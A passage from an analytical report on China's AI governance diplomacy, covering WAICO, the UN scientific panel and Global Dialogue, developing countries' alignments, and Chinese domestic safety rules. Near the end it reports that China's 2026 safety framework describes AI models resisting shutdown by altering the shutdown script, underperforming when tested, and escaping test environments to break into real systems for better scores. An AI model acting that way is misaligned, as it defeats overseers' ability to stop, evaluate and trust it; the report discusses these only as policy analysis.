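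At the same event, Xi said the world must avoid creating a "new historical injustice in AI". Blablová infers that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them. This differs sharply from Bletchley, where governments asked how to restrain the developers of the most powerful systems.

### The panel and the Dialogue

While China was preparing WAICO, the UN was creating two AI bodies that China supported but did not design. A group of experts advising the Secretary-General first proposed them, and governments committed to creating them when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025, a month after Li's speech, by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. According to the UN's record of the meeting, their purpose is to promote sustainable development and close digital divides.

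The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and reports every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society and serve for three years (Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington). They sit as individuals rather than as government representatives, and no more than two may come from the same country.

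More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres chose 40 and submitted them to the Assembly as a single list. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

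China voted for the list, which included two Chinese experts and two Americans. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia also voted for it. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that a country had called a vote (UN).

The UN panel's work partly duplicates the *International AI Safety Report* that came out of Bletchley. Unlike the report, the panel answers to an assembly in which every country has a vote, and it covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Its wider membership may help governments in poorer countries trust its findings, but its broad subject will leave its members less time for the severe risks that prompted the Bletchley report.

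The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments compare their policies and look for common approaches. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls it the first platform on AI governance to bring governments and other interested groups together under an Assembly mandate. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (UN, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended, as did more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel finished its first report in time for the session.

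The session's main product was a summary by the two chairs. Its recurring themes were closing gaps in AI, strengthening infrastructure and skills, protecting human rights and children, and including people outside government. The chairs identified areas where views were converging, but their summary committed no one. After nearly three years of talk about a UN role, the Geneva summary bound governments even less than the Bletchley Declaration, which its participants had endorsed by name.

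China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on "Bridging AI Divides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. The divide was an obvious subject for Beijing, which speaks at the UN for countries that lack these resources, but a slightly uncomfortable one because China is one of the two countries that hold most of them.

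### American opposition

The White House had published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before Li proposed WAICO. In a section entitled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the Trump administration complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the ITU had promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration instructed the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence.

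This plan required American diplomats to compete inside international organizations. The administration's tone soon hardened. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

The General Assembly voted on the scientific panel in February because the United States requested a vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN regional office UNRIC, records the American objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

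This description of the panel was exaggerated. Its forty members write an annual report and cannot dictate to anyone, and China had no more members than the United States. But the UN's climate panel, which also only reviews research, has influenced several rounds of treaty negotiations by establishing what governments accept as fact. Officials who oppose global rules on AI might reasonably want to object before a similar process begins. By voting almost alone, though, the United States did nothing to stop the panel and lost the chance to shape it with its allies.

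The vote was convenient for Beijing because it let China appear as a defender of the UN alongside France, Japan and most of the developing world, without giving anything up. The 117 countries in favor were voting for a panel that Guterres and his advisers had proposed, and many of them would have done so whatever China thought, so their votes do not show support for Chinese leadership.

The administration also organized governments that shared its outlook. *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reports that 35 countries endorsed an American-backed Joint Statement on AI Opportunities in June 2026. It also describes Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect supplies of chips and computing equipment, and says Western experts see WAICO as a counterweight to it. The agency is not neutral about an organization that includes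 Russia, but it notes that WAICO and Pax Silica have different purposes.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that within roughly six weeks in summer 2026, the G7 leaders hosted the heads of AI companies in France, the UN held its Dialogue in Geneva, and China prepared for its meeting in Shanghai. By then the United States was working mainly through groups of chosen partners, while China was supporting the UN and building a group of its own.

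### A UN-centred order with a separate organization in Shanghai

WAICO is not part of the UN, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is awkward for the Chinese government, which has insisted since 2023 that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. The institution it created is based in Shanghai, and its founders signed the agreement at a ceremony that China hosted.

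| | WAICO | UN Scientific Panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | A treaty that 29 countries signed in July 2026 | The General Assembly, August 2025 | The General Assembly, August 2025 |
| Who takes part | 38 founding members by November 2026 | 40 experts serving as individuals | All UN members, with companies and civil society |
| Task | Training, matching supply with demand, support for the UN | An annual scientific report | Regular discussion of policy |
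| China's part | Founder, host and first to ratify | Voted for the members; two experts | Spoke on closing gaps in AI |
| American part | Not a member | Voted against the members; two experts | Opposes UN governance of AI |

Beijing answers that WAICO supports the UN. Its founders accepted the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of its three priorities is to help carry out decisions UN members have already made. Guterres has lent this answer some weight by attending the signing, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, and saying that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. He wants money and attention for development, which gives him reasons to be polite to a large donor, but he did not have to attend.

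A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, published after China ratified the agreement, argues that the new organization is also needed because AI governance is badly fragmented, developing countries have far too little representation, and the technology is advancing too fast for governments to wait.

The fragmentation argument is weak, because adding another organization does not reduce fragmentation. The complaint about representation is justified about the G7, the OECD or the network of testing institutes, but it does not explain why the new body should be outside the UN, where developing countries already have a majority and two AI bodies open to all were about to begin work. Speed is a better argument. WAICO's founders signed less than a year after Li's proposal, while a UN agency with 193 members might take many years to negotiate and could face American obstruction over its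 budget.

However, American obstruction cannot fully explain China's proposal. China announced WAICO a month before the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, and seven months before the United States voted against the panel's members. At the time of the announcement, China could have expected trouble from the Trump administration, but it had not yet tried working through the UN and failed.

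Chinese officials make the best case for WAICO only indirectly. The panel writes reports and the Dialogue holds discussions, but neither trains civil servants, builds laboratories or helps a ministry choose a model. An organization that did those things well would fill a real gap. It is also not unusual for a powerful state to host an international body, as the United States does with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which both have their headquarters in Washington.

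Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing increasingly uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. In his view, China's version of multilateralism rests on cyber sovereignty and leaves human rights law with little effect on how governments manage technology. He thinks WAICO could matter without replacing any existing body, because training officials, coordinating research and setting technical standards gradually change what people regard as normal practice. Members could then promote the Chinese approach in more influential forums.

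Caster adds that China is selective about UN processes, preferring those that governments control to those that give companies and campaigners a formal role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. The Geneva Dialogue, with its thousand outside organizations, is closer to the second kind. Right after the Dialogue, the chairs met civil society groups, academics and companies at a session that *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) describes.

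His argument is about what WAICO might become, and he concedes that China's bid to lead is still "more aspirational than impactful". Blablová is more sceptical that much has changed. On present evidence, she thinks WAICO mostly brings together work that China already does with individual countries. But she expects it to give Beijing a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

If she is right, the two parts of China's policy contradict each other less than they appear to. WAICO's members have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. If China regularly trained their officials and supplied their technology, it could secure much of its support before a vote. It would then have good reason to keep praising the UN, because its own organization would strengthen its position there.

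WAICO does not yet meet Morse and Keohane's test for a challenge to an existing institution, because its rules do not conflict with those of the institutes that grew out of Bletchley. It is a new body with a coalition behind it, though it is unclear how dissatisfied most of the members are. The institutes compare ways of testing advanced models, and WAICO's three priorities do not include such tests. Kenya, a founding member of the institutes' network, has signed the WAICO agreement without any apparent difficulty.

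A conflict could still develop over standards. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will accommodate different approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. Blablová thinks the standards may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. WAICO could spread weaker safeguards along with the models, or its members could use it to demand better testing from their Chinese suppliers.

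## How developing countries responded to both projects

In 2023, most developing countries had no place in the main AI talks outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a UN expert board appointed by António Guterres, counted which countries took part in seven international AI efforts, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven countries took part in all of them, 118 in none, and the other 68 UN members in some. IISD, a sustainable development institute, quotes the UN's warning that AI's development was "in the hands of a few multinational companies in a few countries".

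The choice of efforts made the gap look wider. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which only G7 members could join, so at most seven countries could have taken part in all of them. The board also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Had it included any of these, very few countries would have been left out entirely. But the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven were still missing from the smaller groups, where governments discuss details, and a vote in the General Assembly does not make up for that.

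China published its Global AI Governance Initiative without asking other countries to sign it, so there is no list of signatories to compare with Bletchley's. Its later organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), recruited members mostly from countries that Bletchley had left out. Of the first 37 members named by SESEC, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

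### Six countries that signed at Bletchley

If the two projects competed for followers, one would expect the developing countries that signed at Bletchley to have avoided China's. Sponsoring the Chinese-led resolution and attending the launch of China's Group of Friends don't help show whether they did, because both required so little commitment that the United States did them too.

The later summits and WAICO are more useful, as is Pax Silica, the American-led group on chips and supply chains. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists 24 members of Pax Silica.

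| Country | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi declaration, 2026 | WAICO's first 37 members | Pax Silica, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

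Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya supported both projects. Kenya went furthest, since it also helped found the network of AI safety institutes.

Nigeria's row is harder to interpret because it may reflect a policy, or only a ministry that was busy with other things in February and July 2026. WAICO also officially had 38 members by November, one more than SESEC's list, so a country missing from the list could have signed since.

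Indonesia's case shows that even a signature on a treaty is weak evidence of allegiance. At a cabinet meeting on 13 July, three days before the ceremony, President Prabowo Subianto ordered his government to sign the treaty, according to ANTARA, the Indonesian state news agency. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed, linked the decision to economic growth and the UN's development goals. He also said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities.

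Another Indonesian official, Angga Raka Prabowo, expected more from WAICO. Starr quotes him as calling it "an integral part of global AI governance and equitable technology transfer". He may be disappointed, since China agreed in its own UN resolution that owners of technology could set the terms for sharing it.

Russia had yet another purpose. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped to use WAICO to promote Russian AI abroad. A government can join a Chinese organization to find customers for its own products without following China's lead.

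### Support through regional groups

China also sought support through groups where it already had influence. ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists an AI cooperation forum that China held in May 2025 with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic group of ten Eurasian countries.

BRICS leaders went further and issued their own declaration on the global governance of AI at their July 2025 summit. BRICS (2025), the summit's separate main declaration, highlights it alongside a framework on climate finance and a partnership against diseases linked to social conditions. China could expect BRICS to be receptive to its views, but Brazil put AI governance high on the agenda. Brazil chaired the group that year and had made the subject one of its six priorities, Brasil de Fato reported.

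WAICO membership is a better measure of the support China's regional ties have produced than communiqués like these are. The counts below use SESEC's list and include China in the groups it belongs to.

| Group | Countries | Among WAICO's first 37 members | Some of the absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 10 | 9 | India |
| BRICS, counting Saudi Arabia | 11 | 7 | India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
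| ASEAN | 11 | 7 | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand |
| African countries with diplomatic ties to Beijing | 53 | 13 | Egypt, Nigeria, Rwanda |

China did best among its neighbours in the SCO, where only India stayed out. The African result is weaker than one would expect. By the end of July, three-quarters of the 53 countries in the last row had not joined WAICO, although all of them belong to the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, China's main diplomatic forum with the continent, and Beijing had chosen Zambia to help lead the Group of Friends. In Latin America, five countries were in WAICO (Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica) and five were in Pax Silica (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama).

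China's projects drew less support when they required more commitment from governments. Its UN resolution had 143 sponsors, while the WAICO agreement has 38 signatories. Part of this gap exists because WAICO is new, but many governments that backed the resolution have so far not joined the organization.

Overlap is also rarer at this level. Most of the six countries in the first table signed nearly every summit declaration, but Kazakhstan is the only country on the lists of both WAICO and Pax Silica. Its government joined the Chinese body willingly. It sent a deputy prime minister to sign, and Xinhua quotes President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praising China's leadership and saying WAICO could become a leading international institution.

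The lack of overlap between Pax Silica and WAICO could mean that governments felt they had to choose between Beijing and Washington. It could also reflect which countries each organiser approached, since Pax Silica needs countries with a part in the chip supply chain and WAICO is looking for countries that want training and technology. Either way, it is poor evidence of rivalry with Bletchley, because Pax Silica did not grow out of the British summit and deals with supply chains, not the testing of dangerous models. Where developing countries did seem to choose, they chose between China and the United States.

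### What India, Brazil and African governments wanted

India was the most important absentee from WAICO. It was not among the founding members, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian magazine India's World, describes the launch as China's move from competitor in AI to "aspiring architect" of its governance. If the Indian government shares that view, it has little reason to help China, especially while their long border dispute remains unsettled.

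The 2026 summit was also India's own project, and LatestLY notes that India gave the themes of the New Delhi declaration an Indian name, "chakras". At home, India approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of more than 100 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), in part to give Indian researchers and start-ups cheaper computing power. In January 2025 it announced an AI safety institute. India borrowed the idea of such an institute from Britain, joined an American supply chain group and competed with China for the attention of poorer countries, so it is hard to describe it as following any of them.

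Brazil agreed with China that the UN was the right venue for AI governance, but the two did not agree on everything. In 2023, Brazil had called the General Assembly the best forum for AI. At the Paris summit, foreign minister Mauro Vieira again asked for a UN role and for adequate representation of developing countries, O Mundo Diplomático reported. He also warned that AI could seriously harm democracies if a few actors controlled it without checks. In its texts, China asks for AI to be distributed more widely but does not express his concern for democracy.

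Brazil had also kept its ties with richer countries. It had worked in the Global Partnership on AI since 2020 and planned to do more there in 2025, according to O Mundo Diplomático (2024). The partnership's December 2024 meeting opened in Belgrade on the day that China and Zambia launched their Group of Friends in New York. Brazil and the host, Serbia, later became founding members of WAICO.

Some Brazilians also wanted to adopt part of the Bletchley model. *Um AI Safety and Opportunities Institute para o Brasil*, a proposal from the Rio de Janeiro think tank CEBRI, describes a national institute that would be independently governed, share its testing methods with counterparts abroad, and address AI's opportunities as well as its dangers. The proposal does not commit the government, which had not signed the Seoul statement, but it suggests that Britain's idea of a testing institute appealed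 to people who did not want to copy Britain's priorities.

The African Union approved its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, two months before China presented its capacity-building plan. The strategy puts development first, calling for more African data, skills and computing power, and treats managing risk as one part of the work. China's offer of help with infrastructure, language data and training covered much of what African officials had just said they needed. That may have been good diplomacy, but because the African strategy came first, agreement between African and Chinese texts does not prove Chinese influence.

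African supporters of WAICO also want a say of their own. TICON Africa, a non-profit group for technology professionals, welcomed the organization as a source of expertise and investment. The group's president, David Gowu, argued that African countries should help write AI standards, not just adopt other people's, according to ITEdgeNews. If WAICO's standards turn out to be mainly Chinese, his complaint about the West will apply to WAICO too.

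The group also mentioned trade. China had recently extended duty-free access to exports from all 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations. Access to the Chinese market could matter much more to a trade minister than an AI treaty, and signing the treaty is an easy way to stay on good terms with Beijing. This is another reason not to treat membership as approval of China's ideas about AI.

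African countries also had partners outside both projects. Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed an AI declaration in 2022 through the Digital Cooperation Organization, a Saudi-based group whose members also include Pakistan, Oman and Morocco. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reports that every member signed. Rwanda later agreed to run an AI fellowship programme with the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, covering ethical governance and exchanges of skilled workers (iAfrica). The Gulf states can offer money and computing power, which gives small countries another source of help with AI.

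### What China delivered

China's clearest promise is training. The 5,000 places that Xi offered in July 2026 are spread over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or about 19 for each of the 53 African countries if they received every place. This would be enough to train the staff of a small regulator, which could be valuable, but it would do little for a country's workforce. The places were still only a pledge, although China had been running workshops on a much smaller scale since 2024.

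At the 2026 World AI Conference, Fudan University launched a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South. CGTN's *World AI Conference* quotes Chen Zhimin, Fudan's vice-president, as saying that the university's new reports would "showcase" the perspective of China and the Global South, so visitors could expect some advocacy along with the research.

Training cannot fix a shortage of computing power, and China has offered more plans than hardware to address it. It intends to open centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa and Latin America. Mazu, the weather-warning system that Xi offered to share, may prove the most useful of China's offers because it already exists and a country could benefit from it without building a data centre.

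The work of an older centre for the BRICS countries suggests that China's needs may come first. In July 2025 the centre set up a committee of companies and published its first major result, a framework that a Chinese official, Wei Liang, said would guide AI firms' global expansion (China Daily, *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation*, 2025). Firms from any BRICS country could use the framework, but China has by far the most AI firms ready to expand.

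China has delivered most through models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded nearly one billion times by August 2026, according to a press report that Chatham House cites. The figure overstates the number of users, because one developer may download many versions, and it includes downloads in rich countries. But developers can use the models now without applying to a ministry or attending a conference.

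The best Chinese models are free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte each, a common method, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a user would need at least ten to load the model, and more to serve many people at once. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer but are less capable. A government without a data centre can therefore use the best Chinese models only by renting computing power, often from a foreign company, so it remains dependent on outsiders.

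It is also debatable whether these models count as Chinese aid. Companies released them for commercial reasons, and the state can take credit only for allowing the releases. American companies do the same on a smaller scale. Chatham House mentions Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, which is also free to download.

### What Western governments delivered

Western governments announced more money than China did, at least at first. The £80 million announced at Bletchley for African AI projects had named funders. On 23 September 2024, two days before Wang Yi presented China's plan in New York, the US State Department and eight companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, announced a partnership worth more than $100 million. It was meant to give developing countries access to models and computing credits, train people and support local data sets. The partnership was closer to what the African Union had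 asked for than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

The governments behind these promises then cut the budgets that paid for such work. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the agency that ran most American development aid. Britain announced it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Both governments now had less to spend on new projects, though neither decision was about AI and projects with money already set aside could continue.

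Other Western efforts went through the UN. In June 2025, Italy and the UN Development Programme opened an AI hub in Rome to support companies and projects in Africa. China was therefore not the only government working through the UN to reach African partners.

The two sets of promises are difficult to compare because China tends to announce numbers of workshops and training places, while Western governments announce sums of money, some of it as credits for their own companies' services. A developing country would learn more from the number of officials who can now test a model before their ministry buys it, or the hours of computing time that local researchers have used. On either measure, a modest programme that lasted ten years could do more than a larger one that ended with a change of government. China has kept its development initiative going for five years, which counts in its favour,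 although its AI training has barely begun.

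## Chinese domestic policy as evidence of concern about AI risk

Chinese diplomats could win goodwill abroad by talking about AI risk. Regulators had less to gain from repeating the warnings to Chinese companies, which would have to pay for any safeguards. Domestic policy is therefore a good test of the strategic reading. If that reading is right, domestic policy would rarely address severe risk, or would impose no duties when it did.

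The significance of a Chinese government text on AI depends partly on which agency issues it. The science ministry, which sent Wu Zhaohui to Bletchley, worked on China's early AI plans and on non-binding guidelines, but the main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes two bodies under it as critical to compliance and risk management: TC260, a committee that writes technical standards, and CNCERT, the national cyber emergency centre. The state planning commission has coordinated AI policy across the ministries since ChatGPT's debut, though outsiders can't tell how well. A warning that the science ministry endorsed at a summit would affect Chinese companies only if these other agencies took it up.

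### What the law requires

China had binding rules on generative AI before the Bletchley summit. Under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The chatbot's output has to respect "core socialist values". The measures do not cover a model that a company has trained but not released to the public in China, although a developer would most want to discover dangerous abilities at that stage.

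The measures built on older rules about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which had introduced official safety evaluations. Sheehan explained in 2024 that those evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that violated citizens' economic and social rights. Regulators have since applied the same tools to other problems. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a constantly changing system of mandatory registration and testing. It now includes labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the companion rules forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

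China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added a passage on AI, but issue #23 of Concordia AI's regular briefing, *AI Safety in China*, found no new binding duties for developers in it. The briefing also reported that experts were still drafting AI laws a year later.

Severe risks appear mainly in texts that place no duties on companies.

| Domestic text | Severe risks | Content control and social stability | Legal force |
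|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Not covered | Main purpose | Binds companies that serve the public |
| Party decision, July 2024 | AI safety listed near disasters and biosafety | AI-generated content, in a separate section | Directs officials |
| Safety framework 1.0, September 2024 | Frontier risks, in brief | Threats to the "traditional social order" | None |
| Xi's Politburo remarks, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks", not specified | Not separated from other risks | Directs officials |
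| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | Weapons misuse, loss of human control | Information content, jobs, dependence on AI | None |
| Companion chatbot rules, 2026 | Not their subject | Protection of minors | Binds companies |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | Deception of testers, resistance to shutdown, autonomous cyberattacks | Illegal content, bias, emotional dependence | None, but regulators may consult it |

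The Party decision came from the Third Plenum, where top leaders set economic and social policy for about five years. They called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", is ambiguous, Sheehan inferred their meaning from where the clause appears, in a passage on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale dangers in mind, not chatbot content.

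The follow-up texts were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Chinese officials have to show that they are carrying out a plenum decision, but companies break no rule by ignoring it.

### Three versions of a safety framework

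According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 and stated that its purpose was to implement the Initiative. Xi had announced the Initiative less than a year earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework a "toolbox" for later rules, not a law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that it already included frontier risks.

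In the much more detailed 2025 revision, TC260 warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The Initiative did not include any means of stopping a system, so the domestic text was stronger on this point.

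Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called TC260's revision the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source models, including that criminals could retrain them. They found the remedy unsatisfying because TC260 proposed only more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to the revision.

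Chinese discussion of AI still closely links severe risks with social stability. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, said the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Although the first two aims have often been used to justify censorship, the framework's weapons and shutdown clauses would be of little use to a censor.

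TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, describes models that refused a shutdown command and altered the shutdown script to keep running. Others deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also said that AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and called for work on shared principles against "catastrophic risks". It still named innovation as the first priority.

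China had not signed the Seoul ministers' warning about such models, but its own guidance now described the same behaviour with examples. Chinese officials had also left these dangers out of the texts they presented at the UN in 2024. China's warnings are thus most specific in its domestic guidance and vaguest in its diplomacy, which is nearly the reverse of what the strategic reading predicts.

All three frameworks came with an official English version, so foreigners were part of the intended audience. Sheehan and Singer considered this and still judged the 2025 text mainly domestic. The government released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, and a week later took a different project to the UN, a plan to help other countries use AI throughout their economies. The third version also came out in mid-September, which makes it less likely that officials wrote it for Xi's visit to Washington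 later that month.

The frameworks can also lead to rules. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to apply it. The standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Chinese companies also have reason to follow the document because their regulator supervised it.

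### Xi's remarks

On 25 April 2025, Xi held the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He emphasized achieving superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips and software, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, an American research centre. But he also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, as China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reported.

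ChinaTalk thought this might go further on safety than any earlier statement directly from Xi. The wording resembled papers that a new Chinese safety body had circulated at the Paris summit two months before, which suggests that the body's experts had influence. The evidence is limited because the Party chose what to publish, and the fullest public account, as DigiChina's *Forum* on the session notes, is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency.

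In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that measures to prevent loss of control must keep up with the technology. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, identifies this as his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, she doubts that it shows he shares the fears of safety researchers abroad. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

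### Discourse power

Chinese writers on foreign policy often use the term *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power", for a country's ability to influence how others define and describe an issue. The last syllable can mean either "power" or "right", so the term also implies a right to be heard. Xi told the Politburo in 2021 that China needed international discourse power to match its strength. Britain used the same kind of influence when it made "frontier AI" the subject of the Bletchley summit.

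In its 2026 framework, TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk and accuses "individual countries" of maliciously cutting off the supply of chips and software. In the Chinese text of his Shanghai speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), Xi similarly asks countries first to keep AI under human control, then to oppose overstretching the idea of national security. If other governments accepted this definition of AI safety, Washington's chip policy would count as a safety risk.

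A government that wants discourse power also needs substance behind its words, so the term doesn't necessarily support the strategic reading. Sheehan and Singer see the framework partly as an attempt to lead by example with a worked-out "Chinese approach". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech, argues that to lead credibly, China must engage with concerns that other countries share. China's international ambitions could therefore be one reason for it to make serious domestic policy.

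### The scientists and their access to officials

Some leading Chinese scientists warned about AI risk before their government did. In 2021 Gao Wen, who heads a major AI laboratory and led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on machines that could repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpassed people. He and his co-authors expected the result to be catastrophic without countermeasures. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry included human control of AI in a set of ethical norms, three months before China first made a similar demand about weapons in Geneva. This supports the view that China's concern is sincere, since the language on human control had a domestic source and was not simply written for diplomats.

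The best-known of the group is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In October 2023 he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned in a paper that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, was also an author. Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists soon took part in the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, and signed a joint statement.

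At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The signatories included Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already joined the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments, as MIRI records, although others in China suspected that such calls served Western competitors.

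Sheehan argues that academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States because they fill the government's advisory bodies while Chinese business leaders keep a lower public profile. This influence is the most plausible explanation for how severe risks came to appear in official documents, and the order of events fits it. But officials may not agree with the scientists who advise them, and the scientists disagree with each other. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted an urgent shift in research towards safety. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* counts Zhou and Huang Tiejun, who leads a similar state-backed laboratory in Beijing, among the most outspoken on safety. Both run institutions that depend on the state, so officials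 evidently tolerate such warnings.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition based at Tsinghua University, is the nearest thing China has to the safety institute that Sheehan had suggested watching for. Experts launched it around the Paris summit in February 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it includes Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT already evaluate AI systems.

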